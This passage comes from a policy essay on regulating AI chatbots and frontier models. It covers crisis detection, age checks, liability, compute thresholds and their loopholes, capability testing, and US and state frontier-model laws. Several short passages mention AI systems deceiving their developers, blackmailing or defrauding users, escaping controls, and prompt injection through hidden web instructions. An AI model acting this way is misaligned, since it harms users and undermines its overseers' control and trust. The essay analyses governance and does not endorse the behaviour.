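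California still uses the word "capable", but only to define which chatbots its law covers. This use is safer because a chatbot that barely meets the definition faces an assessment rather than a ban. As general assistants gain memory and a warmer manner, more of them will meet the definition without any change in the law.

### Can a chatbot recognise a crisis?

Several states require companies to detect suicide risk with "evidence-based" methods. Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, knows of no highly accurate, validated method that works at scale outside clinical settings. Chatbots respond fairly well when someone states a plan, but they often miss vaguer signs. In one test, a user wrote that they had been wondering about death lately, but not how or when it would happen. The model treated this as a philosophical question and offered no help.

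False alarms would be common even with a good detector. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are at risk, and the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 900 people who are at risk and 49,950 who are not, so fewer than 2% of the people flagged would be at risk. Showing all of them a crisis number would be a minor intrusion, but notifying about 50,000 families would be a much greater one. A law that requires the company to contact parents therefore needs a higher threshold than one that requires it to show a crisis number.

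Miers and Yeh argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that companies afraid of lawsuits will refer users to a crisis line at any mention of distress or end the conversation, which can deepen shame and drive people to places with less oversight. They cite a study of more than 1,000 Replika users, 30 of whom said the chatbot had helped them avoid suicide. Those reports describe what users believed, and the study cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot.

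Miers and Yeh want lawmakers to consider shielding companies from some liability, but this would weaken the incentive to fix a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Connecticut's approach seems better. If a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after a first referral, the chatbot must respond in a way consistent with good clinical practice. This allows the chatbot to keep talking with the user, although the law does not define good clinical practice.

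Detecting users at risk also conflicts with privacy, because a company has to analyse their conversations and infer something about their mental health. Hanson points out that privacy laws in Washington and Connecticut restrict the use of such inferences.

### Age checks and useful tools

To give minors special protection, companies have to identify them. New York requires companies to apply the restrictions to every user until they have determined that the user is an adult, and a user's own word is not enough. They must offer a way to prove age that either needs no government identity document or keeps the user anonymous to them, and they must delete the information used for the check afterwards. California lets companies skip the check if they give all users the protections meant for children. An adult who values privacy might then have to accept the restricted version.

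*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) proposes that parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up, and that apps check for this signal. Adults would not have to prove their age, and companies would collect no extra data. But the signal would protect only children whose parents used it. Adam Raine's mother, Maria, said that many parents had not understood the dangers when Adam was using ChatGPT.

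Tech companies also complain that the definitions are too broad. New York's covers ChatGPT as well as apps sold as companions. Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group, called the law's language vague and said that protecting children should not mean cutting them off from learning tools. But a law limited to apps sold as companions would not have covered the case California's law is named after, because Raine was talking to a general assistant.

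The objection is stronger for particular features. New York exempts chatbots for research or technical help only if they cannot respond on other topics, and a homework tutor built on a general model may be hard to limit to schoolwork. The law also restricts the use of personal or health information from an earlier session. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a sweet that contains peanuts. The law may bar the chatbot from using the earlier information to warn the child. An exception for safety warnings would solve this.

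### Design rules made in court

Courts also make design rules, one case at a time. In an American product liability suit over a defective design, the victim usually has to show that the maker could reasonably have used a safer design. The developer of the hypothetical assistant would have trouble disputing this, because its own test showed that removing engagement from the reward prevented 75% of the harm.

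The same test could also help victims prove causation. In a civil case, a victim normally has to show that the defect more likely than not caused the injury, and a 75% chance would meet that standard. A victim who blamed the newer, more capable model could show only a 10% chance. Courts differ on how far they accept statistics as proof in an individual case.

Lawsuits over chatbots have mostly concerned deaths. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled several on undisclosed terms, including one over the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had become obsessively attached to a chatbot. Adam Raine's parents are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods. In October 2026, eight states also sued OpenAI, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with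 kids*.

Social media companies faced similar claims earlier and on a larger scale. Thousands of teenagers, schools and states accused them of designing their products to be addictive, and the cases began to reach trial. In August 2026 Meta settled with many states and agreed to strengthen its protections for children. CBS News reports that the settlement involved 29 states and was worth up to $18 billion, while Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes a settlement of up to $17.1 billion between one of the largest platforms and 47 states, Washington, D.C., and American territories. California has since added a civil penalty of up to $1 million per child for platforms that negligently harm children.

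Such sums can change how a company designs its products, but other companies cannot learn from a settlement which features a court would have found defective. Liability also works better for some harms than for others. A death is visible and a grieving family may sue, so two of the conditions that Shavell identified are easier to meet. Someone who slowly loses friends because of a chatbot may never recognize the cause. Legislators have more reason to write the design rule themselves for harms like that.

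Investigations can show how revenue affects design. Mondaq reports that the Federal Trade Commission ordered Google, Character.AI, Meta, Snapchat and OpenAI to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test companion products for harm.

### When a design rule restricts speech

The First Amendment limits what American legislators can require of products that communicate. Courts usually review a law that targets particular content more strictly than one that regulates how a product works. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot because nearly everything it does consists of words.

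Litigation over social media feeds has settled part of the question. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, has challenged many state laws. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as expression, but it did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also expression. A company that defends its feed as an editorial choice therefore has a stronger case than one whose feed follows whatever holds attention. Courts have since let California's feed restrictions proceed.

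Other rules have fared worse in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that the parts of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code requiring platforms to assess and restrict content probably violated the First Amendment. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that courts have also blocked a Virginia rule on time limits and a Colorado law on social media warnings. Connecticut's SB 5 includes both kinds of rule. From 2028, platforms must limit minors to an hour a day of recommended content by default and display a health warning. Morrison Foerster reports that the first warning each day must fill at least 75% of the screen for 30 seconds, so the warning rule may face a similar challenge.

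The Setzer case produced an early ruling on chatbots. In May 2025 the trial judge declined, at that stage, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech, and let claims about defects in the app's design go forward. The case settled before an appeals court could review the ruling.

It is harder to call a chatbot's words the company's speech if nobody at the company chose them. If the company shaped them through training and instructions, its free speech claim is stronger, but so is the victim's claim that the company designed the harmful behaviour.

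Rules on notifications, memory and hours of use are probably easier to defend than rules on what a chatbot may express, although Virginia's experience shows that even a time limit may not hold up. New York's bans on opinions and flattery look most vulnerable, because a regulator would have to read the replies and decide, for instance, whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" is encouragement or flattery. Connecticut's enacted law avoids some of this trouble. It drops the clause on validating beliefs, which DLA Piper thought could lead to claims of political bias, and forbids excessive praise only when it is used to prolong a conversation.

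### Who has to fill in the forms

Use-based rules raise fewer questions about speech, but they can place duties on far more people. Texas HB 1709, a 2025 bill on AI decisions that materially affect access to jobs and services, also counted the small choices leading to a final decision as decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the possible effects on a company that advertises a job.

Suppose a company uses a language model to draft a job advertisement, posts it on a social network whose algorithm chooses who sees it, and buys software to rank the applicants. A manager then picks someone from the ranking. Any of the three tools could affect who gets the job.

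| Step | Texas HB 1709: any material effect | Connecticut SB 5: substantial factor in an employment decision |
|---|---|---|
| A language model drafts the advertisement | Arguably covered | Probably not covered |
| An algorithm chooses who sees it | Arguably covered | Probably not covered |
| Software ranks the applicants | Covered | Covered if the ranking meaningfully alters the outcome |

If the Texas bill's risk plan and impact assessment took 25 hours for each tool (an invented figure), the company would spend 75 hours on its three tools. That would be 15 minutes per hire if it hired 300 people a year, but 75 hours if it hired only one.

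Ball and Ramakrishnan use a small business as their example, but the bill exempted users that the federal Small Business Administration classes as small. The heaviest burden relative to size would therefore have fallen on companies just too large for the exemption. Small companies might still have paid more for their tools, since the bill also required developers and distributors to write assessments.

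The broad wording did serve a purpose. If an algorithm shows a job ad mainly to young men, many women and older people will never apply, and a rule that covers only the ranking of applicants will miss the discrimination. A legislature could address this directly by regulating the company that runs the advertising algorithm, which has the data and can spread the cost of compliance over millions of ads.

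In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broadly worded AI Act of 2024 before it took effect. The act covered systems that assisted in a consequential decision or were "capable of altering" its outcome, so it too contained a kind of capability test. The replacement, SB 189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies more on notices to the people affected, as does Connecticut's law. From October 2027, employers in Connecticut must tell applicants the name and purpose of a covered tool and what personal data it uses.

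A notice is easy to provide, but an applicant who learns that software ranked the candidates still cannot tell whether the ranking was fair. In Connecticut, employers also cannot defend against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of such software, and courts may consider whether they tested it for bias. This rule requires no forms and holds employers responsible for a biased program much as they would be for a biased manager.

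Mandatory testing would also be more practical for a system built for one task than for a general chatbot. Wang and colleagues explain that such a system has a clear goal, a limited range of inputs and known outcomes to compare with its predictions, so different testers can repeat the same test. A legislature could therefore require audits of software that ranks job applicants without requiring them for a model that helped write the job advertisement.

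Rules on use work only if the user can see and control the danger. An employer can describe how it ranks applicants, but it usually cannot discover that a model learned during training to deceive people. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of an AI system that blackmails or defrauds its own users, a case where placing a duty on those users would make little sense.

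## Rules on model capabilities

Model-based rules put duties on developers because developers have a better chance than their customers of discovering what a model learned in training. These rules use two kinds of trigger. A compute trigger covers any model whose training took more than a set number of operations. A capability trigger covers any model that can do something dangerous in tests, such as breaking into a well-defended network.

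Rules on model capabilities mostly require the developer to test the model, protect its weights from theft, add safeguards such as refusals and monitoring, report test results and accidents to a regulator, or delay the release while someone else examines the model. Each duty leaves gaps. For example, delaying releases would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved.

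### How many operations a training run takes

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume they average 40% of full speed.

1. At full speed, the chips together perform 50,000 × 10^15 = 5 × 10^19 operations a second.
2. At 40% utilisation, they perform 2 × 10^19 a second.
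3. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds.
4. The run therefore takes about 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. American bills have mostly used 10^26. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives California's SB 1047 and a 2026 federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as examples.

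| Run on the same 50,000 chips | Total operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days at 40% utilisation | 1.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 45 days at 40% | 7.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 90 days at 25% | 9.7 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 6 days at 40% | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes, just | No |

Halving the run puts the developer below the American threshold but still at nearly eight times the European one. Compute also depends on utilisation, so an outsider who knew only the number of chips and days could not tell whether the 90-day run had crossed 10^26 operations.

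These thresholds are totals, so a slow cluster can reach them by running for longer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second and about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered both models above 10^26 operations in total and data centres capable of more than 10^20 a second, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). If a cluster with half that speed had been used to train a model above the first threshold, its owner would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

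### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available way to decide which models to examine more closely. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check it without learning how the model works. A rule based on compute is also hard to evade, since a developer that cuts compute usually ends up with a weaker model.

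The threshold also exempts small developers. The 90-day run uses 108 million chip-hours, which would cost $216 million at a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour. Toner and Fist (2023), summarising workshops on how to regulate frontier AI, considered this exemption attractive because it protects competition.

Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a filter. A developer whose model crossed the compute threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needed. The regulator could require some precautions from the start, as long as it lifted them if they proved unnecessary.

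It is unclear whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it. But cheaper chips let smaller companies cross it, and experience may show that models just above it are harmless. Both would be reasons to raise it. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer goes from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 20 months.

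### Why compute is becoming a weaker guide

The argument for compute assumes that a model's capability is largely fixed when training ends. Reasoning models weaken this assumption because they do better when they spend more computation on each answer. More computation also allows more attempts. A model that solves a hacking task in 5% of attempts will succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts about 92% of the time. An attacker can usually tell which attempt worked, because that attempt gets into the network.

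Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a model that reasons for longer or samples many answers might need only 10^24 training operations to reach a capability that would take 10^26 in a model that answers in one pass. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes measuring capability as a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and the compute used to answer. With equal weights, a 10^26 model that uses one unit of compute per answer scores 26 + 0, and a 10^24 model that uses 100 units scores 24 + 2, so the two count as equally capable. But users choose how much compute to use on answers after release, so a developer could not calculate a model's score in advance, and compute would lose one of its main advantages as a measure.

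Distillation also separates capability from training compute. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student acquires much of the teacher's skill with far fewer operations. If the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the student took 10^24, the student falls well below either threshold under a law that counts only its own training. The EU's law also counts operations used to generate synthetic data, which would include those the teacher uses to write examples. But Recital 111, which defines this count, doesn't mention the operations used to train the teacher.

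Ansari reports four other ways around compute thresholds, which Pistillo and Villalobos identified in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025): fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute to generate answers.

Even an honest developer may be unsure which compute to count. Biden's order did not say whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. The EU does count it, but Heim and Koessler would leave it out, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as the main training run and other companies repeat it many times. That argument is weaker than it was in 2024, since developers now use much more compute for post-training.

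Failed runs raise a similar problem. If a developer abandons one run after 3 × 10^25 operations and then completes another of 8 × 10^25, it has used either 8 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26, depending on whether the rule counts the abandoned run. The European Commission (2025) needed a separate annex in its guidelines to explain what developers should count and how to estimate it. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, companies do not always track the exact figure.

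Strict duties above a threshold also encourage developers to report a total just below it. Toner and Fist compare this to the US rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to split large payments into smaller ones.

### Gains that do not come from the model

Spending more compute on answers is one kind of non-model gain, an increase in capability that does not come from a better base model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans et al., 2026) describes three kinds.

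Inference gain comes from using more computation per answer. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by using a method that combines many attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several well-known benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times more text.

Systems gain comes from the tools and software built around a model. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. Attackers can do this too, and in autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex hacking system around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

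Asset gain comes from something the developer does not have, such as a government's classified list of software flaws or data on enhanced pathogens. It is hard to measure because the people who hold such assets rarely share them. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute would have.

A developer's tests before release cover only the tools and budgets that its testers thought of. If someone publishes a better tool six months later, the model becomes more capable with the same weights and training compute. Goemans and colleagues therefore want developers to keep testing after release and to work with national security agencies that hold secret data. They would also place duties on companies that build unusually capable systems on other companies' models. They consider monitoring by cloud providers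 too, but doubt that enough of it would be legal or commercially viable.

Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or block the use of a model after training. Major companies already sell or run the basic technology for 15 of them, but none worked adequately against a state that runs the models itself.

Goemans and colleagues want regulators to keep existing model-level rules and use these measures to complement them. One objection is that the base model still limits what a system can do, since the best-known system-level gains, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They answer that non-model gains let more people reach a dangerous level of capability even if the highest level stays the same. If so, model-level rules are useful for finding a new danger when it first appears but less useful for stopping its spread. Nine of the eleven researchers work at Google DeepMind,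 which has an interest in sharing responsibility with downstream companies and cloud providers.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability trigger avoids the problem of counting operations, but it depends on the quality of the tests. A typical evaluation works like this:

1. The tester chooses a threat, such as an attack on a company's network, and writes tasks that resemble it.
2. The developer supplies a version of the model that will not refuse, and the tester gives it tools and a budget.
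3. The tester tries different instructions and software to get the best performance out of the model, a process called elicitation.
4. The tester compares the result with a threshold set in advance.

A high test score shows that the model has the capability, but a low score shows only that this tester failed to bring it out with this budget. Goemans and colleagues think finding a model's absolute limit is increasingly hopeless, and they favour estimating what an attacker with given resources could get from the model in a given time.

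Capability rules can also discourage developers from testing thoroughly. Suppose (all figures invented) that special duties apply to any model that solves half of a set of hacking tasks. In an ordinary test, the model solves 35%. A more thorough test would cost $2 million, and the developer thinks the model has a 30% chance of reaching 50% on it. Reaching the threshold would delay the release and cost $100 million in sales. The thorough test would therefore cost the developer $32 million on average, while skipping it would cost nothing unless the model later caused harm that someone traced back to the model.

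Combining the two triggers removes part of this incentive. If every model above a compute threshold must undergo testing, a developer cannot avoid the duty by choosing not to investigate what its model can do. It can still test half-heartedly, so the law would also have to set a minimum testing budget or require an outsider to do the testing. Toner and Fist mention a different design, in which a law covers many developers but lets them earn exemptions. Developers would then want to run tests, but undemanding ones, so this design needs the same minimum budget.

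Large developers already use capability thresholds voluntarily. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have frameworks that call for stronger security and safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. It objects that these frameworks pay little attention to who should be allowed to use the capability. For example, a hospital's security team and an anonymous customer might reasonably get different versions of the same model.

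### Open-weight models

Most of the duties become ineffective once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can no longer monitor users, withdraw the model or keep its safeguards in place. Testing before release therefore has to cover what a hostile person could turn the model into with further training. Later testing can still be used to warn potential victims, but the model will remain available.

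The EU exempts some open-source models from part of its rules, but not those that pose systemic risk, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. Models licensed only for research or non-commercial use do not qualify either. A US law requiring a licence to publish model weights would raise the question of whether weights count as speech, which Vagle (2026) considers unsettled in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

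Foreign models are even harder to regulate. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. The American government had held back both American models for weeks. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that other countries would not follow American rules.

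A short delay can still be useful if defenders spend it repairing the flaws that a new model finds. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking skill, which suggests how long defenders have. An extra month would add substantially to that, although it would not help against a rival that had already caught up.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied only to models that met both a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a cost threshold of $100 million. At the example's invented price of $2 a chip-hour, the halved run would have cost $108 million but used too few operations to be covered. If chip prices then fell by half, a run of exactly 10^26 operations would cost about $69 million, and the bill would not have covered that either. The cost threshold would have protected small developers, but it would also have exempted increasingly powerful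 models as chips became cheaper.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The objection is stronger against SB 1047 than against the filter that Heim and Koessler propose, because the bill applied its full set of duties to any model that crossed both thresholds, whatever the model could do.

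### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The EU uses two thresholds for training compute. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers of such models have basic duties, such as complying with copyright law. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

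Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model also falls into the higher category, regardless of its training compute, if technical evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. Caputo expects the compute threshold of 10^25 to matter more in practice, because the Commission cannot evaluate every general-purpose model and can use the threshold to choose which ones to examine.

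A developer in the higher category must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave (adversarial testing), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

These rules usually don't apply to a company that modifies someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company counts as a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, that is about 5 × 10^25 operations, or five times the threshold at which a new model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. The rule spares thousands of ordinary businesses, but it takes little account of how much a little fine-tuning can change a model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run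 can raise a model's capabilities as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports that about 30 publicly available models had crossed the 10^25 threshold by April 2025, while only two had crossed 10^26. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission can change the number by itself, but Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 it still had not committed to doing so, although tens more models were about to cross the threshold.

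### The American pre-release review

The United States has moved towards a capability trigger. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking skill. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which they choose with the government. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). The order rules out any mandatory licence.

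The order's threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also skilled at hacking. The 30 days also begin before a release, which leaves out models that a developer uses only internally.

Participation is voluntary, but events in June made it look less so. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from the public for 19 days. On 26 June OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, delaying the wider launch until July.

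*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The Center is a left-leaning think tank, but Ball, who served in the Trump administration, takes a similar view in *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, 2026). A White House official, however, told CNBC that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. People outside the negotiations cannot know how freely OpenAI agreed, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

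The administration finished the framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question. About 100 organisations had early access to new models by August, according to De Mooy, but the government had published no criteria for choosing them. CNBC's sources said that future partners would need explicit government approval. A bank with early access could repair its software before attackers got the same tool, which a competitor without access could not do. The Center for American Progress adds that a president could secretly favour one party or company.

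The secrecy also extended to testing abroad. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that the administration asked developers not to give AISI new models before release, then later withdrew the request. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the American government's testing centre has stopped publishing its research and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

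Some secrecy makes sense, since a published hacking benchmark would let developers train their models to the test and might help attackers. But De Mooy points out that American export controls long combined public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, with classified methods of assessment. A government could do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review while keeping the tests secret. De Mooy also wants a fixed deadline, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power.

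A bill introduced in Congress on 10 November 2026 includes a similar deadline. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the American AI Security Act would make developers give the NSA access before they release a covered model or a substantially modified version. The NSA would test whether the model can help with hacking or with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. This makes the length of a delay predictable, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by running out of time.

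### A companion app on an ordinary model

Suppose a small firm builds a companion app on Llama-3.1-8B and designs it to make users feel guilty for leaving. Training that model took 7.5 × 10^23 operations, which the cluster in the example could perform in about ten and a half hours. The total is less than a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk but above its 10^23 line, so the model's developer, Meta, may have basic duties. Those duties do not cover how another company's app treats users who try to leave. The firm would become a provider only if it used more than 2.5 × 10^23 operations to modify the model, and the European Commission would then limit its duties to documenting its changes.

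A lower threshold would not solve the problem. It would cover many harmless models and require their developers to test them for hacking skill and guard them against theft, neither of which protects a lonely user. A capability trigger would have the same flaw as Connecticut's abandoned test, because almost any chatbot can write a goodbye that makes the user feel guilty, and what matters is how often a particular app sends one.

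Switching to a frontier model would not make the app safer. The model's developer would have to carry out every test and report every serious incident, while the firm kept the same instructions. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes risks to fundamental rights and safety, so the Commission could ask the developer to address large-scale manipulation. But the developer did not write the app's instructions and may never have seen them.

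## Rules on the companies that develop frontier models

To apply a rule on models, a regulator has to count training operations and decide when a modified model becomes a new one. The company trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would avoid both tasks because it depends on what a developer spends, regardless of which models it trains.

### Banks and drugs

American law generally regulates drugs product by product, but applies different rules to banks according to their size. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to how each product becomes dangerous. Developing a drug takes years, and once a pill has left the factory, its maker can rarely do anything that makes it riskier. But a failure inside a bank can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight, so regulators have to watch the bank itself.

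Supporters of regulating developers think AI is closer to banking than to drugs. A chatbot may become unsafe after release because someone finds a new way around its safeguards, or hides instructions on a web page that an AI agent will read. Open-weight models fit neither comparison well. As with a pill, the developer can do little after release, but other people can still make the model more dangerous.

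The sample clause sets a threshold of $1 billion, based on what a company spent in the previous calendar year or plans to spend in the current one. A covered company might then report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities in any model it was training, storing or running, and report major decisions in between, so the rules would not have to define what counts as a new model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe risks that a rule on any single model would miss:

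- A foreign government steals a secret training method and builds powerful models of its own.
- An employee sabotages the company's safety systems.
- A company uses a model internally, for instance to trade on financial markets, and the danger depends partly on its other software and staff.
- Dozens of small models work together, or a skilled agent that knows nothing about biological weapons works with a weaker model that does.

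A company that spent $2.4 billion a year could try to evade the clause by splitting the work among three subsidiaries that spent $800 million each. But AI regulators could look at who controls a group of companies, as banking regulators already do, and there are so few frontier developers that such a scheme would be easy to spot.

The harder objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They think strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement, so they favour investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They still want special rules for the largest developers, because new dangers are likely to appear there first.

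### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that bases developers' duties on both training compute and revenue. Developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations have basic duties, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further ones. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, has a similar structure.

| Law or bill | Test for the higher tier, besides 10^26 operations | Outside review | Start |
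|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | None required | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | None required | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Annual audit from 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Annual audit | Not law |
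| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Annual audit, plus a report on adequacy at least every six months | Not law |

California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new frontier model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The state can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause does not mention smaller developers, although their safety staff can sue if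 they face retaliation for reporting a danger.

Under the narrow definition of an incident, a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A thief could therefore hold a dangerous model for months before the developer had to report the theft. The California State Assembly noted in its analysis that amendments had limited some categories to incidents that cause harm and had reduced the maximum fine from $10 million.

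New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but shortens the deadline to 72 hours, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, to run the scheme. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and renewing it every two years, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, and AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* reports that it rises to $3 million for later violations.

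Illinois added annual audits by an independent third party, which neither of the other states requires, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that large developers have until 2028 to publish their frameworks.

The California and New York laws address some of the risks on Ball and Ramakrishnan's list. Both cover internal use, and both require large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from both insiders and outsiders. But neither mentions secret training methods, and a group of small models would not count as a frontier model, however well they worked together.

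There is little evidence yet on compliance, because only California's law is in force. The state keeps incident reports out of its public records, and its first summary of them, which will be anonymised, is due in 2027. Outsiders can see whether a developer has published a framework but cannot easily check whether the developer follows it.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is stricter than the state laws in several ways. It counts a loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably cover an event like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Under the state laws, a loss of control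 that injured nobody and fell short of a catastrophe would count only if the models had deceived their developer to escape its controls in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model, including its development and internal use:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
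2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding.
4. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.

Anyone who breaks an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could mean up to 10 years in prison. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose its main product for 45 days before a judge considered the evidence. That is more than twice as long as Anthropic withdrew its models in June.

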